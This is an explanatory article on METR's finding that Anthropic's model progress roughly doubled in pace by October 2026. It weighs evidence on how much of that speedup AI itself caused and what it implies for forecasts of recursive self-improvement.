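Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

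The main public evidence for the acceleration is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is larger than this interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than assumed, the same test scores amount to a larger recent gain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well.

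When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the doubling only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make a comparison with them misleading.

Naam, writing after METR's report, adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field for a while, partly because others have already shown what works. The record score on Epoch AI's public index kept rising by about 15 points a year in 2025 and 2026, which fits this explanation. METR also accepts that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it is.

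Even so, a slow start can't easily explain all of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when progress across the field sped up, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's earlier rate was typical of the field, it already included that speedup before it doubled.

### The models nobody outside could see

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of the report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

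Adding them changed the result. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that somebody who looks only at public models can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate of progress never changed. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

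A one-time jump in progress and a lasting change in its speed look alike at first. The table compares a jump worth six months of progress from a single model, after which progress continues at its old rate, with a lasting doubling of that rate. The figures are average rates since the change, as multiples of the old rate.

| Time since the change | One jump worth six months | Lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
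| Six months | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One year | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Two years | 1.25 | 2.0 |

Each later model therefore helps separate the two explanations. A single jump would have to add about eleven months of progress to produce an average of 1.9 over a full year. By Todd's account, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, while Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates more than eight. That is four to six months more than expected, or between a third and a little over half of what a single jump would need.

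METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration over the year. The newer models also kept up the faster pace. Forecasting AI Futures, like Todd, had suggested that the jump might come from an unusual amount of computing power and prove temporary, which was a reasonable guess from the public data.

Anthropic's private estimates were also higher than its public ones. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, in the private version the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research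 group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Whether the acceleration is slightly below or slightly above a factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Ajeya Cotra describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought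 those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is making progress twice as fast as before, the simplest reading is that other causes alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times the old one, and AI raised it from there to 2 times. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

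The guess applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Most of the evidence METR used to weigh these causes is not public.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that how much AI contributed remains an open question. This conflicts with METR's guess less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, not in staff, data or computing power for experiments. Higher spending can also reflect greater use of AI. If a company pays for millions of hours of work by AI agents, the money counts as an input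 even though the agents do the research.

The case for a large contribution from AI would be stronger if there were clear evidence that AI did much of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to accelerate the work that people still lead.

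Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and does not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. They also saw early signs that it might do so soon. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

### What employees say about their own productivity

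People who use AI at work report much higher figures than 1.7. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees voted by clicking on emoji, and an individual's productivity isn't the same as the company's progress. The work on ten experiments may now take one day instead of ten, but the experiments still have to wait for computers, and a researcher who can try every idea will also try the worse ones.

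In an earlier survey, which METR (2026) published in May, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median respondent said that AI made work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to think that even these answers were too high.

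Counts of code don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure only quantity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR found that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. The assumption about code quality is doubtful, because AI makes it easy to write more code than a task needs.

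### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

The first splits the growth of effective compute into software growth and hardware growth. If software normally provides half of the total and hardware keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally provides two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

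Cotra then allows for experiments by assuming that labour and the computing power to run them matter equally, so improving software three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the likely increase in labour at 4 to 9 times, because part of the acceleration may have other causes.

Finally, she argues that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary gain may be about tenfold after several months, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, though she calls her own figure very uncertain.

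The second step squares the result of the first, so a small change in METR's estimate changes the final result a lot. The table applies the first two steps to METR's central estimate and to the two rates METR said wouldn't surprise it, on the assumption that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Required pace of software progress | Required labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
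| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

At the lowest rate, the required gain is about what respondents to METR's May survey reported. At the highest, it is larger than even Anthropic's employees claim. The argument therefore can't independently confirm METR's estimate, but it does show what else people have to believe if they accept that estimate.

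A tenfold gain in labour is also hard to reconcile with an AI that can't yet do the most important work alone. Unless some tasks can substitute for others, a gain that large would require AI to do 90% of the work. Perhaps extra experiments make up for scarce judgement, AI makes researchers much faster even at the parts they still lead, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR supposes.

In April, the Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely. The author added that believing in such a gain would make them expect powerful AI far sooner. If Cotra is right, Anthropic passed the fourfold mark within about six months.

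### Sixteen minutes of unaided work

Company data on the length of tasks AI can finish during real research suggest that AI is much weaker. In November, OpenAI updated its September figures with a longer series and a new method. Google released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam calculates that the AI at Google succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, which includes an increase he made to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. When he converts ECI scores, which are based on benchmark results, into time horizons, he finds that they overstate the task length by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

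A difference in how tasks are timed could explain part of the gap. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI measures its tasks by the speed of its own experts, that could explain a factor of 10, which leaves a gap of a little over 3. The rest may come from real work having vague goals and results that can't always be checked automatically.

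Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which is more important for takeoff than its current size. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if the real time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about twenty months. But he finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If growth stays that slow, a loop that needs AI to carry out long research projects alone could be many years away.

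These results don't contradict METR's, because they come from other companies and measure something else. An AI that can work unaided for only sixteen minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher checks its work and steps in when it goes wrong. OpenAI's own data suggest that people often step in. They had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

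But Naam's figures do limit what one can infer from the doubling at Anthropic. METR based its estimate on well-specified tasks and says the acceleration may not extend to messy ones, a caveat that the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani repeat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If AI improves twice as fast at tasks with clear answers but slowly at choosing what to work on, researchers will spend more and more of their time on that choice. The pace of progress would then level off as people became the bottleneck.

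Naam cannot check this for Anthropic because the company has not published comparable data. He calls that irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

### How forecasters responded

METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They reasoned that research gets harder as easy ideas run out and that much of AI progress depends on computing power, so a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

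Many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Cotra calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and says that, taken at face value, it implies much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

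Mowshowitz changed his mind less, because he had already expected something like this from what the companies were saying. He thinks the speed-up puts Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam finds that the same scenario overstates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because benchmark progress may have sped up sooner than the scenario supposed, while the ability to finish long projects alone has fallen far behind the scenario.

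Cotra writes in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic's pace instead stays at twice the old rate, the next year will bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every six months, the year will bring a little over four years of progress, and if it doubles every three months, nearly eleven. One doubling over the past year is too little evidence to tell which of these paths progress will follow, particularly since AI was probably not the main cause when the acceleration began.

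METR found no strong evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would block further progress in the next twelve months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz finds the lack of observed bottlenecks alarming, but one would also expect to observe none if the bottleneck were a kind of work that AI has not yet reached.

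### Runaway loops and fading ones

If METR is roughly right, AI's help probably does make a difference to AI research. Otherwise, hiring, better data or a correction of earlier scores would have to explain the whole doubling. They might explain much of it, especially in late 2025, but they would have to keep doing so while researchers gave more of their work to AI.

The doubling also counts against the hypothesis that the loop has no noticeable effect until AI does all the research. If that were true, the pace at Anthropic should not have changed noticeably while people still ran the work. In its review in May, METR had already faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and its later findings suggest that this possibility was real. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff can still argue that most of the acceleration will come at the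 end, but not that there will be no sign of it beforehand.

A doubling in the rate of progress is consistent with gradualism, because Christiano's account implied some early acceleration. A forecaster who in October 2025 expected Anthropic to continue at its old rate would have been about eleven months behind by October 2026. That error is large, but it built up over several models and did not require a jump. METR's findings therefore give people who expect continuous progress more reason to expect it to be very fast.

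The doubling is only weak evidence about whether the feedback loop will keep accelerating progress or fade, as the two invented worlds from the feedback equation show. In world A, returns to research are just high enough for AI to keep accelerating its own progress, and in world B they are slightly too low. Suppose that in both worlds AI takes over all the research, the stock of computers stays fixed, and the pace of software progress immediately doubles. The table shows the pace after that as a multiple of the pace before AI took over.

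| Time since the doubling | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One year | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Two years | 2.6 | 1.5 |

METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which covers the whole range in the table. With measurements this imprecise, someone could observe either scenario for two years without knowing which it was.

The real case is even harder to interpret, because AI has not taken over all the research at Anthropic and the company keeps buying computers. As AI takes on more tasks, the pace could rise for a while even in world B. A further increase in 2027 would be a reason to worry about what AI could do by the end of that year, but it wouldn't prove that the loop can sustain itself.

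Better evidence would be a comparison between the growth of research labour, which now includes AI labour, and the improvement in algorithms. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its spending on AI agents over time, but the estimates are among the evidence that Anthropic removed.
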